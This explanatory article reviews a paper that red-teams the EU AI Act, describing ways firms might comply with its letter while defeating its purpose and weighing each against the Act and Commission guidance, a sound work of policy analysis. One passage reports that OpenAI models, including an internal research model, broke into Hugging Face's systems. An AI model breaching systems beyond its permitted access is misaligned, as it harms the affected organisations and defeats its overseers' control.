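# Rui-Jie Yew and Co-authors on Avoision and Red-Teaming the EU AI Act

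## What is avoision, and why look for it in the EU AI Act?

Avoision is conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The word combines "avoidance", which is lawful, and "evasion", which is not, and it covers the disputed cases between them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. It gives firms a reason to attempt avoision, because how heavy a firm's duties are depends on the legal class of its product. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) mapped ways a firm might exploit this and sorted them into three tiers, as a tool to help lawmakers and enforcers find weak points.

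Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian presented the paper in Athens in June 2025 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Yew was then a doctoral candidate at Brown University, working on computer science and law. Venkatasubramanian, also at Brown, was Yew's adviser, and Marino was at the University of Cambridge. Yew and Marino contributed equally. Their paper is a set of hypotheses. They acknowledge that the Act was too new for there to be much evidence of how firms respond to it, so they rely on precedents, many of them American, from other fields of law. No court had yet interpreted the Act, and they concede that rulings could make some of the strategies they describe implausible.

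Yew and co-authors take the term "avoision" from the legal scholar Leo Katz, whose *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996) deals with evasion, blackmail, fraud and similar puzzles of the law. In tax, someone who moves savings into an account that the government made tax-free avoids tax as lawmakers hoped, and someone who hides income evades it. Avoision falls between the two. Ronald Turner applied the idea to American labour law in 2001, and Rebecca Giblin and Jane Ginsburg applied it to copyright in 2014, writing about Aereo, which streamed broadcast television through thousands of tiny antennas, one per viewer, so that each stream might count as private. The US Supreme Court ruled against Aereo the same year, an example of the risk that a firm practising avoision takes when it relies on its own reading of the law.

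### Red-teaming a law

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The practice is common in computer security, and AI developers now use it to test their models. According to Yew and colleagues, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) that a loophole in a legal code resembles a vulnerability in computer code. He describes tax lawyers and accountants, they report, as an industry of "black-hat" hackers, people who look for flaws to exploit.

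Chilson (2024), in *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, applied the method to California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write safety protocols and take reasonable care against "critical harms", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Neil Chilson, a computer scientist and lawyer who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that laws may need red-teaming even more than software does, because a legislature may take years to amend a statute, while engineers can usually patch a model quickly. In one of his scenarios, set in 2030, a faulty software update that an AI model had helped to check disables millions of computers and does $400 million of damage, which is below the bill's $500 million threshold. A prosecutor who wants a famous defendant brings a case anyway, relying on a clause about other harms "of comparable severity". In a second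 scenario, an official hostile to AI uses investigations and injunctions to delay new models.

Chilson looks for ways an overreaching official could abuse a law that covers too much, while Yew and colleagues look for ways a firm could escape a law that covers too little. Chilson does list an auditor who follows the letter of the law while keeping the client happy, which is close to avoision, but he doesn't develop the scenario. The difference matters to anyone acting on the findings, because fixing one kind of flaw may create the other. Broad wording that closes a loophole also gives a hostile official more room to overreach.

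### The parts of the Act that matter here

Lawmakers gave the Act two aims, which they restated when they amended it in 2026. It is meant to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation, and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Yew and colleagues also draw narrower goals from the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. These goals include a level playing field for providers and protection for people in the Union even when the provider is elsewhere.

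Most of the Act's rules apply to either AI systems or general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can perform many different tasks. A familiar example is the model underneath a chatbot, though the chatbot itself is a separate AI system.

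The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The next covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, and safety components in products like surgical robots. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and must put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Below that level, the duties are mostly about transparency, and many systems have hardly any. GPAI models are classified separately. The most capable ones are classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computation.

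A firm's duties also depend on its role. Most fall on the provider, which develops a system or model (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer, which uses a system for a non-personal purpose, has fewer. Yew and colleagues call these classes of AI, risk and operator the Act's "consequential categories".

Yew and co-authors expected the Act to be in full effect by 2027, but parts of it have since been delayed until 2028. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. GPAI providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the rules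 for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were late. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

For now, firms can only prepare to avoid the high-risk duties, but their conduct with GPAI models can already be observed. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the Act and found that they were rare. Some developers wrote that the Act does not apply to them because their model is not a GPAI model. That may be correct, but we cannot tell from the statement alone whether it comes from a small developer who has read the definition properly or a firm that is gaming it.

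### Three tests and an invented case

Yew and colleagues include a strategy in their taxonomy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs contrary to the Act's intent "in one way or another", and is economically rational. They consider a strategy economically rational if it offers some tangible benefit over compliance, such as lower costs.

Suppose a firm is building software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use, and plans to launch in spring 2028, a few months after the duties begin. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. One unit sold in time covers all later copies of the same model. So the firm hurries a single copy to a friendly customer in November 2027 and, from the spring, sells thousands more with the design untouched. (It sells only to private employers,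 since systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

The wording of the Act supports the firm, because the European Union's lawmakers wrote in a recital that the date of the first unit is decisive. If the firm had sold nothing until 2028 and backdated an invoice, that would have been evasion. Dropping the ranking feature would have been ordinary avoidance, which lawmakers would have had little reason to regret because it would also have removed the risk.

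It is harder to judge whether the firm is acting against lawmakers' intent. Lawmakers presented the grace period as a way to give providers enough time, and years of unregulated ranking fit badly with protecting applicants' rights. But the firm can reply that lawmakers foresaw exactly this, put it in writing, and wanted to spare industry some of the burden. The method has the same weakness beyond this example, because the Act has two broad aims and several lesser ones. Almost any saving on compliance conflicts with at least one of them and so passes the second test, but many savings also serve another aim, which makes the result hard to settle.

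Whether the manoeuvre is worthwhile depends on how much compliance would have cost. The firm avoids that cost only as long as it doesn't significantly change its design, and for software that is a real sacrifice.

### What compliance costs, and what a breach costs

Yew and colleagues put the cost of bringing some AI systems and models into compliance at up to €400,000, and the overhead on development costs at up to 17%. These figures apply to a narrower group of firms than a reader would guess.

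They cite CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) for the 17% figure. In that post, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, complained that the figure was being misused. CEPS and two partner firms had produced it in late 2020, in a study for the Commission's impact assessment. It applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of all AI systems. Even for those systems, only companies that meet none of the requirements already in their normal business would face the full 17%. A firm that routinely checks its software for accuracy would pay less.

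The source of the €400,000 figure is less clear. The paper cites a 2017 regulation on medical devices, which can hardly contain an estimate for a 2024 law, and a 2024 study of practitioners' views. Mueller had used the same figure for a small or mid-sized enterprise with a high-risk system in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation. CEPS suspected that the Center had added together two CEPS estimates, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system. Those that already have one avoid most of the expense, and costs fall for later products. The 2026 amendments also let all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified version previously open only to the smallest firms, which should reduce the cost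 for the companies most exposed to it.

There are almost no newer official figures. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), officials wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, since most of the Act did not yet apply. They repeated a 2021 estimate of a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for providers of high-risk systems that follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. They also estimated that compliance and verification would cost about a third more without technical standards, but this figure is based on a survey with 44 responses. The 2021 estimates do not cover GPAI models, because lawmakers added those rules later, and nobody has measured the incentive for the developers whose duties are already in force.

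Yew and colleagues cite fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Under Article 99(3) of the Act, that ceiling applies only to the banned practices, and most strategies in the taxonomy concern other duties. A provider or deployer that neglects its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Article 101 sets the same ceiling for GPAI providers. Under Article 99, the limit for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union has now extended that concession to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

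Yew and colleagues explain the appeal of avoision by pointing to heavy fines, which give a firm a reason to stay within the letter of the law. But heavy fines also make it dangerous to misread the law. If a large provider risks a fine of €15 million, a manoeuvre that saves €400,000 is not worth it financially once the chance of that fine exceeds about 2.7%. If the saving is €10,000, the limit is below 0.1%. Real fines may well be smaller, which would raise those limits, and a firm may care more about delay or disclosure than about fees. Still, the third test requires only some benefit, with no deduction for legal risk, so a strategy can pass it without being worth the risk.

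### The three tiers

Yew and colleagues order the strategies by how much of the Act the firm hopes to escape and illustrate each tier with a precedent from another field.

| Tier | What the firm tries to do | Duties that remain if it succeeds | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Place its product or activity outside the Act | None | When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar, unregulated ones |
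| Exemptions | Qualify for the carve-outs for scientific research or open source | None, or a shorter list | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a "research" exemption from whaling rules |
| Consequential categories | Land in a lighter class of AI, risk or operator | Those of the lighter class | Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, which faced easier US environmental rules than a passenger car |

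## How could a firm stay outside the Act or claim an exemption?

A firm that keeps its product out of the Act's scope avoids all of the Act's duties. Under Article 2, the Act applies only if the product is an AI system or a GPAI model and has some connection with the EU. Yew and colleagues look for weak points in both conditions.

### Arguing that the product is not an AI system

Yew and colleagues start from two phrases in the Article 3(1) definition, "machine-based" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Software that only gives advice, which its user is free to ignore, arguably relies partly on people and has no real autonomy. A firm could therefore add a human reviewer to its AI, a layer they call a veneer, and claim that the product no longer meets the definition. They cite legal scholars who have argued that manufacturers can sometimes avoid US medical-device regulation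 by having a medical professional review what the device produces. Using a reviewer to escape the Act would defeat its aim of preventing harm, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice and so pass on its errors and biases. The firm would also have no duty to take the precautions against over-reliance that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems.

The Act's text gives this argument little support. Article 3(1) lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, next to predictions, content and decisions, and a person may ignore a recommendation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for humans to evaluate. They treat the suggestion as a recommendation, which becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. They exclude for lack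 of autonomy only systems that work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which would make no sense if adding a human overseer meant that the product was no longer an AI system.

Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies that cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Under such a law, putting a person nominally in charge of the decision could be an effective way to avoid coverage. The EU's definition has no such condition.

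A veneer can also consist of conventional software. Recital 12 excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems based solely on rules written by people from the definition. A firm could wrap its AI in such software and claim the exclusion. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", since AI-washing means selling ordinary software or human labour as AI. In one design they describe, AI processes the input before a rule-based program draws the conclusion. In another, AI generates data in advance, and an ordinary keyword search retrieves it. In both designs, the AI's errors can still reach the user.

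Under the guidelines, a firm cannot avoid the Act by putting the AI at the input stage, because basic data processing is excluded only where there is no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. Data generated in advance is a harder case. The Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and it does not require every element of the definition to be present in both. Suppose a firm uses a model to score every combination of qualifications and experience, saves the scores in a fixed table, and sells the table with a lookup program. A regulator could reasonably say that the firm built this system with machine learning. That claim would be harder to make about a keyword search over help pages that a chatbot once wrote, though such a search also leaves much less to regulate.

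A firm may have a better chance of staying outside the Act if it actually uses simpler methods. The Commission excluded systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", and any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Its examples are mostly harmless, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. But lenders have long used logistic regression to score credit, and a lender could cite the Commission's remark that many years of established use is a sign of basic data processing. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, the Commission warned against applying the definition mechanically, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

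The crop precedent fits this case better than it fits a veneer, because the seed producers changed their technique, while a firm that adds a veneer still uses the regulated technique underneath. The seed producers' success shows that when a definition depends on technique, firms can look for another technique with much the same result.

### Keeping the AI outside Europe

Article 2(1) covers providers that place a system on the Union market or put it into service there, wherever they are based. It also covers deployers established or located in the Union. Point (c) adds providers and deployers outside the Union if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Yew and colleagues look for ways a firm could profit from the European market without meeting any of these conditions.

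Yew and colleagues give an example from video search. Speech, visual and audio classifiers running outside the EU produce tags for a video. A rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges them into one tag. Only that final tag is sent to the EU, where it improves people's searches. Yew and colleagues suggest that because the final tag came from a program that is not AI, it is less clear that anyone in the EU is using an AI system's output.

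The argument depends on treating the classifiers and the merging program as separate systems. The Commission's guidelines describe AI systems as combinations of hardware and software components, and Article 3(1) does not require every component to be AI. If the provider designed the parts to work together, the merging program is most naturally the last stage of a single AI system, and the final tag is that system's output. Even if they are separate, the firm made the original tags to improve search for Europeans. In Recital 22, the European Union (2024) extended the Act to foreign operators whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", in part to prevent circumvention. Tagging videos for search is also not normally a high-risk use, so the firm would escape few duties, if any, by going to this trouble.

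The argument is stronger when a person replaces the merging program. Suppose an AI system outside the EU ranks job applicants, and a recruiter in the same country reads the ranking and tells an employer in Lyon whom to interview. On a literal reading, the recruiter used the ranking outside the Union, and only a human decision reached Lyon. Yew and colleagues acknowledge Recital 22 but reply that such a decision may not be something an AI system "produced". But the recital's own example is close to this case. In it, a company in the Union contracts out a high-risk activity to a company abroad, whose AI system processes data from the Union and sends back the results. If the recruiter simply forwards the top five names, the employer is using the ranking. If the recruiter reads the applications and often departs from the ranking, the firm has a real argument, but it is paying for labour the software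 was meant to save.

It is unclear how far Recital 22 helps a regulator. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the EU's Court of Justice allows recitals to be used to clarify a rule but not to depart from the articles. But EU courts read laws in light of their purpose, so a purely literal defence is risky.

Moving servers abroad achieves even less, because Article 2(1)(b) applies according to where the deployer is. A bank in Madrid that scores credit on servers in Virginia is still a deployer in the Union. Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers could run their computations abroad, on the grounds that the article covers only deployers in the Union. Robert Litan raised a similar possibility in 1998, when he testified about the EU's privacy directive and doubted that any agency could discipline website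 operators who moved their servers offshore.

Yew and colleagues cite a case in which Google argued that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act did not reach conduct in the cloud and on remote servers. They report in a footnote that the court denied Google's motion to dismiss, focusing on the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. The denial only let the case go ahead, and it concerned American law, but it shows that a court may give more weight to where the affected people are than to where the machines are.

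Training a model abroad is a narrower tactic that targets a single duty. Article 53(1)(c) requires GPAI providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Yew and colleagues note that it is an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, a developer that trains its models in, say, Japan might not have to change anything to follow its policy. Lawmakers anticipated this and wrote in Recital 106 that any provider placing a GPAI model on the Union market should comply with the duty wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower copyright standards.

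Quintais (2025), in *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, distinguishes the Act's copyright provisions from European copyright law. Even if an author has no claim in a European court over copying done abroad, the Commission may still be able to fine the provider for lacking a copyright policy. The required content of that policy for training done abroad is open to dispute, because the most explicit wording is in a recital. The provider's other duties, including publishing a summary of its training data, do not depend on where it trained the model.

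In *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the law firm Weil advises American developers who want to remain outside the Act to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if another firm builds the model into a system and sells it in the Union anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties, as long as the developer's exclusion was clear and unequivocal. A developer that writes such a clause and then ignores European sales comes close to avoision.

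### Keeping a model in-house

A developer could also try to stay outside the Act by never releasing its model. Yew and colleagues do not list this strategy, but whether the Act covers unreleased models became a pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) writes that OpenAI reported an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house.

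Pistillo sets out the legal arguments in detail but calls the question open. The case for coverage is fairly simple for AI systems, because Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supply "for own use in the Union". The case is harder to make for GPAI models, because Article 2(1)(a) covers them only when a provider places them on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

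Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97. A model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers usually connect a model to tools, code and computing resources to get useful work out of it, which makes it part of a system. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover less capable models inside companies but not the most capable ones.

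The best counterargument also comes from Recital 97, under which the duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Weil concludes that internal models are generally out of scope. But the exception is narrow. The European Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product for third parties or affects people's rights in the Union, so a model that screens a firm's European job applicants would probably be covered. Lawmakers also wrote in the recital's next sentence, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

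The Act's text therefore leans towards covering the most capable models. The argument for coverage is weakest on geography. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will read "in the Union", and a model that only staff in California use may have no connection with Europe until something goes wrong.

Guessing wrong about whether the Act applies has become riskier since August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Coverage may also affect whether regulators hear about an accident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

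### Calling it research

Exemptions are the second tier of the taxonomy. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a firm develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm might relabel product work as science. Japan's "research" whaling shows that a declared scientific purpose can cover routine, large-scale activity. But Yew and colleagues also mention US patent cases in which several defendants tried to shelter revenue-raising work under an exemption for "experimental use" and failed.

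The words "specifically" and "sole" make the EU exemption narrow. A GPAI model built for many purposes can hardly meet those conditions, and under Recital 25 any other AI system that a firm uses for research stays within the Act. The recital treats "product-oriented research" separately and exempts it from the Act's duties only until the system goes on the market or into service. It is hard to decide where science ends and product development begins, because the Act defines neither.

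Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH separates scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at developing products or improving production. By analogy, training a small model to study a dangerous behaviour would count as scientific research, while using AI to speed up development of the next commercial model would not. A firm could reply by citing a recital in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which scientific research is interpreted broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work.

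A firm that keeps its research secret breaks no condition of Article 2(6), which does not mention publication. Yew and colleagues have in mind firms that publish nothing, leave out the code, or publish results that only the firms themselves have the hardware or engineers to use. They concede that the Act does not tie the exemption to openness, and rely instead on scholars who see an ethical duty to publish and on the EU's general support for open science. It is doubtful that secrecy defeats a purpose of the Act itself.

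They also describe firms that use research to keep scarce talent away from competitors and to build "patent thickets", clusters of patents that deter others from entering a market. Once few rivals remain, the firm turns the research into a product and gives up the exemption. This would undermine the level playing field that lawmakers wanted. But the exemption contributes little to this strategy. The firm could hire the same people and file the same patents without it. Article 2(8) also already excludes most research and testing before a product launch from the Act, and the Act's duties apply once the product is launched.

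The movement of research work into products is a more serious problem. The same team sometimes does both kinds of work, and research-only datasets have ended up in commercial use, sometimes deliberately, a practice known as "data laundering". A firm could move work into its research arm knowing that some of the results will probably reach customers. The finished product must still meet the Act's requirements, wherever its parts came from. But a regulator would have to trace a dataset or model back through the firm's records, and Yew and colleagues note that firms themselves find it hard to track where their data came from. A firm doing this would rely more on the difficulty of proof than on a gap in the Act's text.

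### Calling it open source

The Act's open-source exemptions are less generous than Yew and colleagues suggest. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or carry transparency duties under Article 50. These exceptions cover nearly all the systems with duties a firm would want to avoid. For GPAI models, Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying documentation to firms that build on the model. Under Article 54(6), open-source providers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative. All open-source GPAI providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

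Open-washing means claiming open-source status while withholding what would make a release useful to others. It defeats the purpose lawmakers gave in Recital 102, which says open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth. Yew and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint that the Act does not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission filled much of that gap in its July 2025 GPAI guidelines, a month after they presented their paper. Under the guidelines, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

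The provider must not monetise the model either, and the Commission counts more than charging a price as monetisation. A provider loses the exemption if it gives the model to academics free but charges companies, if users must buy support to get access, or if the model is available only on the provider's own website with paid advertising. Requiring users' personal data also counts, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. The Commission allows optional paid extras, such as a premium version, alongside a model that is free to use.

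| Form of open-washing | Position under the July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Limiting the licence to research or non-commercial use, capping the number of users, or banning redistribution | Closed |
| Withholding the weights, the architecture or information on how to use the model | Closed |
| Making users sign up first | Partly closed: the provider may verify users for safety or security, without unfair discrimination |
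| Withholding the training data | Mostly open: the provider need only publish a summary |
| Releasing a model that few can afford to run | Open |
| Releasing a model without safety classifiers, watermarking or explainability tools | Open |

A licence can give a small company permission to run a model but not the hardware, so better licence rules would not help the company use models that are too expensive for it to run. The guidelines may also have created a new loophole by allowing licences to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users. A firm could try to present a commercial restriction as a safety measure.

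The guidelines do not stop a dominant firm from releasing a fully open model for strategic reasons. This may help the firm attract researchers, and outside developers may improve an architecture that fits its products. The firm can also undercut rivals by giving away what they sell, which critics call "AI dumping". Yew and colleagues think the exemption could subsidise anti-competitive behaviour.

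If so, the subsidy is small. The firm avoids some documentation and perhaps the cost of a representative, but it saves nothing on models with systemic risk, which probably include its best ones. The conduct is also hard to call contrary to the Act's purpose, because a truly open release gives smaller companies the benefits Recital 102 describes, though those benefits may not last if the dominant firm keeps its next model closed.

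## How could a firm end up in a less regulated category?

In the third tier of the taxonomy, a firm accepts that the Act applies but tries to fall into a category with lighter obligations. Yew and colleagues give the precedent of Chrysler, which chose the distance between its vehicle's wheels to qualify for the easier US environmental rules on light trucks. Light trucks also faced an import tax, so by their account Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars, then removed the rear seats and seatbelts to turn them back into trucks. Ford did much the same with its Transit Connect vans, and in 2019 a US appeals court ruled that Ford owed the higher import duty.

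Chrysler worked with measurable features. The Act has one measurable boundary, the compute threshold for systemic risk. Its other boundaries depend largely on what a provider intends its product to do and on who changed the product later, which leaves more room for dispute.

### Presenting an education product as a general-purpose model

Yew and colleagues argue that high-risk AI systems face more requirements than even GPAI models with systemic risk. A firm that sells AI to schools therefore has a reason to present its product as a GPAI model that happens to be useful in education, which would let it reach the same pupils with fewer duties. The researchers suggest this may already be happening, since companies have brought AI they describe as general-purpose into education.

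But a product that pupils can open and use is an AI system, whatever model it runs on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 GPAI guidelines, a developer that builds its own model into its own system has the duties for both. So the maker of an exam-grading app gains nothing by calling the app a GPAI model. It could sell only the model and let another company build the app, but then that company would get the schools' business along with the high-risk duties.

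The strategy works better with a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, whose provider never mentions grading. Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The chatbot's provider could therefore say that it did not intend the system to be used for grading.

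That argument fails under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because calling the chatbot "general" makes it more likely to be classified as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

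The draft is not binding, and a court might hesitate to treat a provider's silence as specifying a use. The Commission's reading would also make nearly every general chatbot high-risk unless its provider excluded the listed uses in all its materials. A firm that excludes them can still avoid the high-risk category without giving up educational products. Yew and colleagues call education a high-risk domain, but Annex III covers only four uses within it: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits someone, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. A chatbot that explains fractions is probably outside all four unless it also assesses what the pupil has learned.

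### Deciding that one's own system is not high-risk

More directly, a provider whose system does fall under Annex III can decide for itself that the system is not high-risk, if the system meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). Yew and colleagues only briefly mention this "self-grading loophole", which the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and others had already criticised. The Commission's 2026 draft gives examples for each condition.

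| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging errors in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's marks | Proposing a new assessment based on criteria inferred from old ones |
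| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

A system needs to meet only one condition to qualify for the exemption, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is safe. The European Commission accepts that some risks may remain, but it reads the conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people can never qualify. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's performance, reliability or behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants meets none of the conditions, and it also profiles people. Modulos, an AI compliance vendor, says the draft's approach to profiling has in effect closed the exemption to education systems that follow learners' progress.

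Changing the design around the AI does little to move a system into a less regulated category. Requiring human involvement does not by itself exempt a system. If a firm splits a system into modules that each look procedural, the European Commission assesses them together when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the proposal failed in the negotiations, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). EU lawmakers kept registration in the 2026 amendments, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information a provider has to enter.

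Registration gives authorities a list of the systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3), and an authority can ask for the written assessment behind an exemption, so doubtful exemptions are fairly easy to find. The authority can also order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to circumvent them. A firm that wants to avoid attention therefore does better to describe its system's purpose so narrowly that Annex III never applies, because it then has nothing to register under this rule.

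### Staying below 10^25 FLOP

GPAI models with systemic risk face stricter rules than other GPAI models. Their providers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Yew and colleagues expect some firms to stay just below this threshold with models that may be as risky as those just above it.

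For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model trains on). The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. The model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer could stop at 16.5 trillion and probably lose very little capability.

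Uncertainty in the measurement gives a provider more room to stay below the threshold. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 could have a true figure of up to 1.17 × 10^25. The provider may calculate from the model's architecture, as above, or multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. A provider that deliberately reported the low end of a range would not be giving its best judgement. But if one sound method gives 9.5 × 10^24 and another gives 1.05 × 10^25, the rules do not clearly stop the provider from choosing the first.

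The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
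| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments | No |

Yew and colleagues list distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, as a way to stay under the threshold. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That model then generates 1 trillion tokens of private data. This takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, since generating text requires two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. The developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on this data and 9 trillion other tokens, using another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the larger model's training does not count. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would drop to 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

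The European Commission treats whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell whether two models are distinct. A regulator could therefore argue that a developer's own distilled model is legally the same model as its parent and has the same duties. But that argument is hard to reconcile with leaving the parent's compute out of the distilled model's total.

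Decentralised training offers a weaker defence. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could spread training over many devices, some of them inaccessible, and so have a reasonable excuse for not knowing how much compute it used. But the formula for estimating compute requires only the numbers of parameters and tokens, wherever the chips are. The Commission also expects providers to estimate compute before the main training run and to monitor it afterwards. A developer might really lose track of its compute if the training data stayed on users' own devices, but it could still work out an upper limit.

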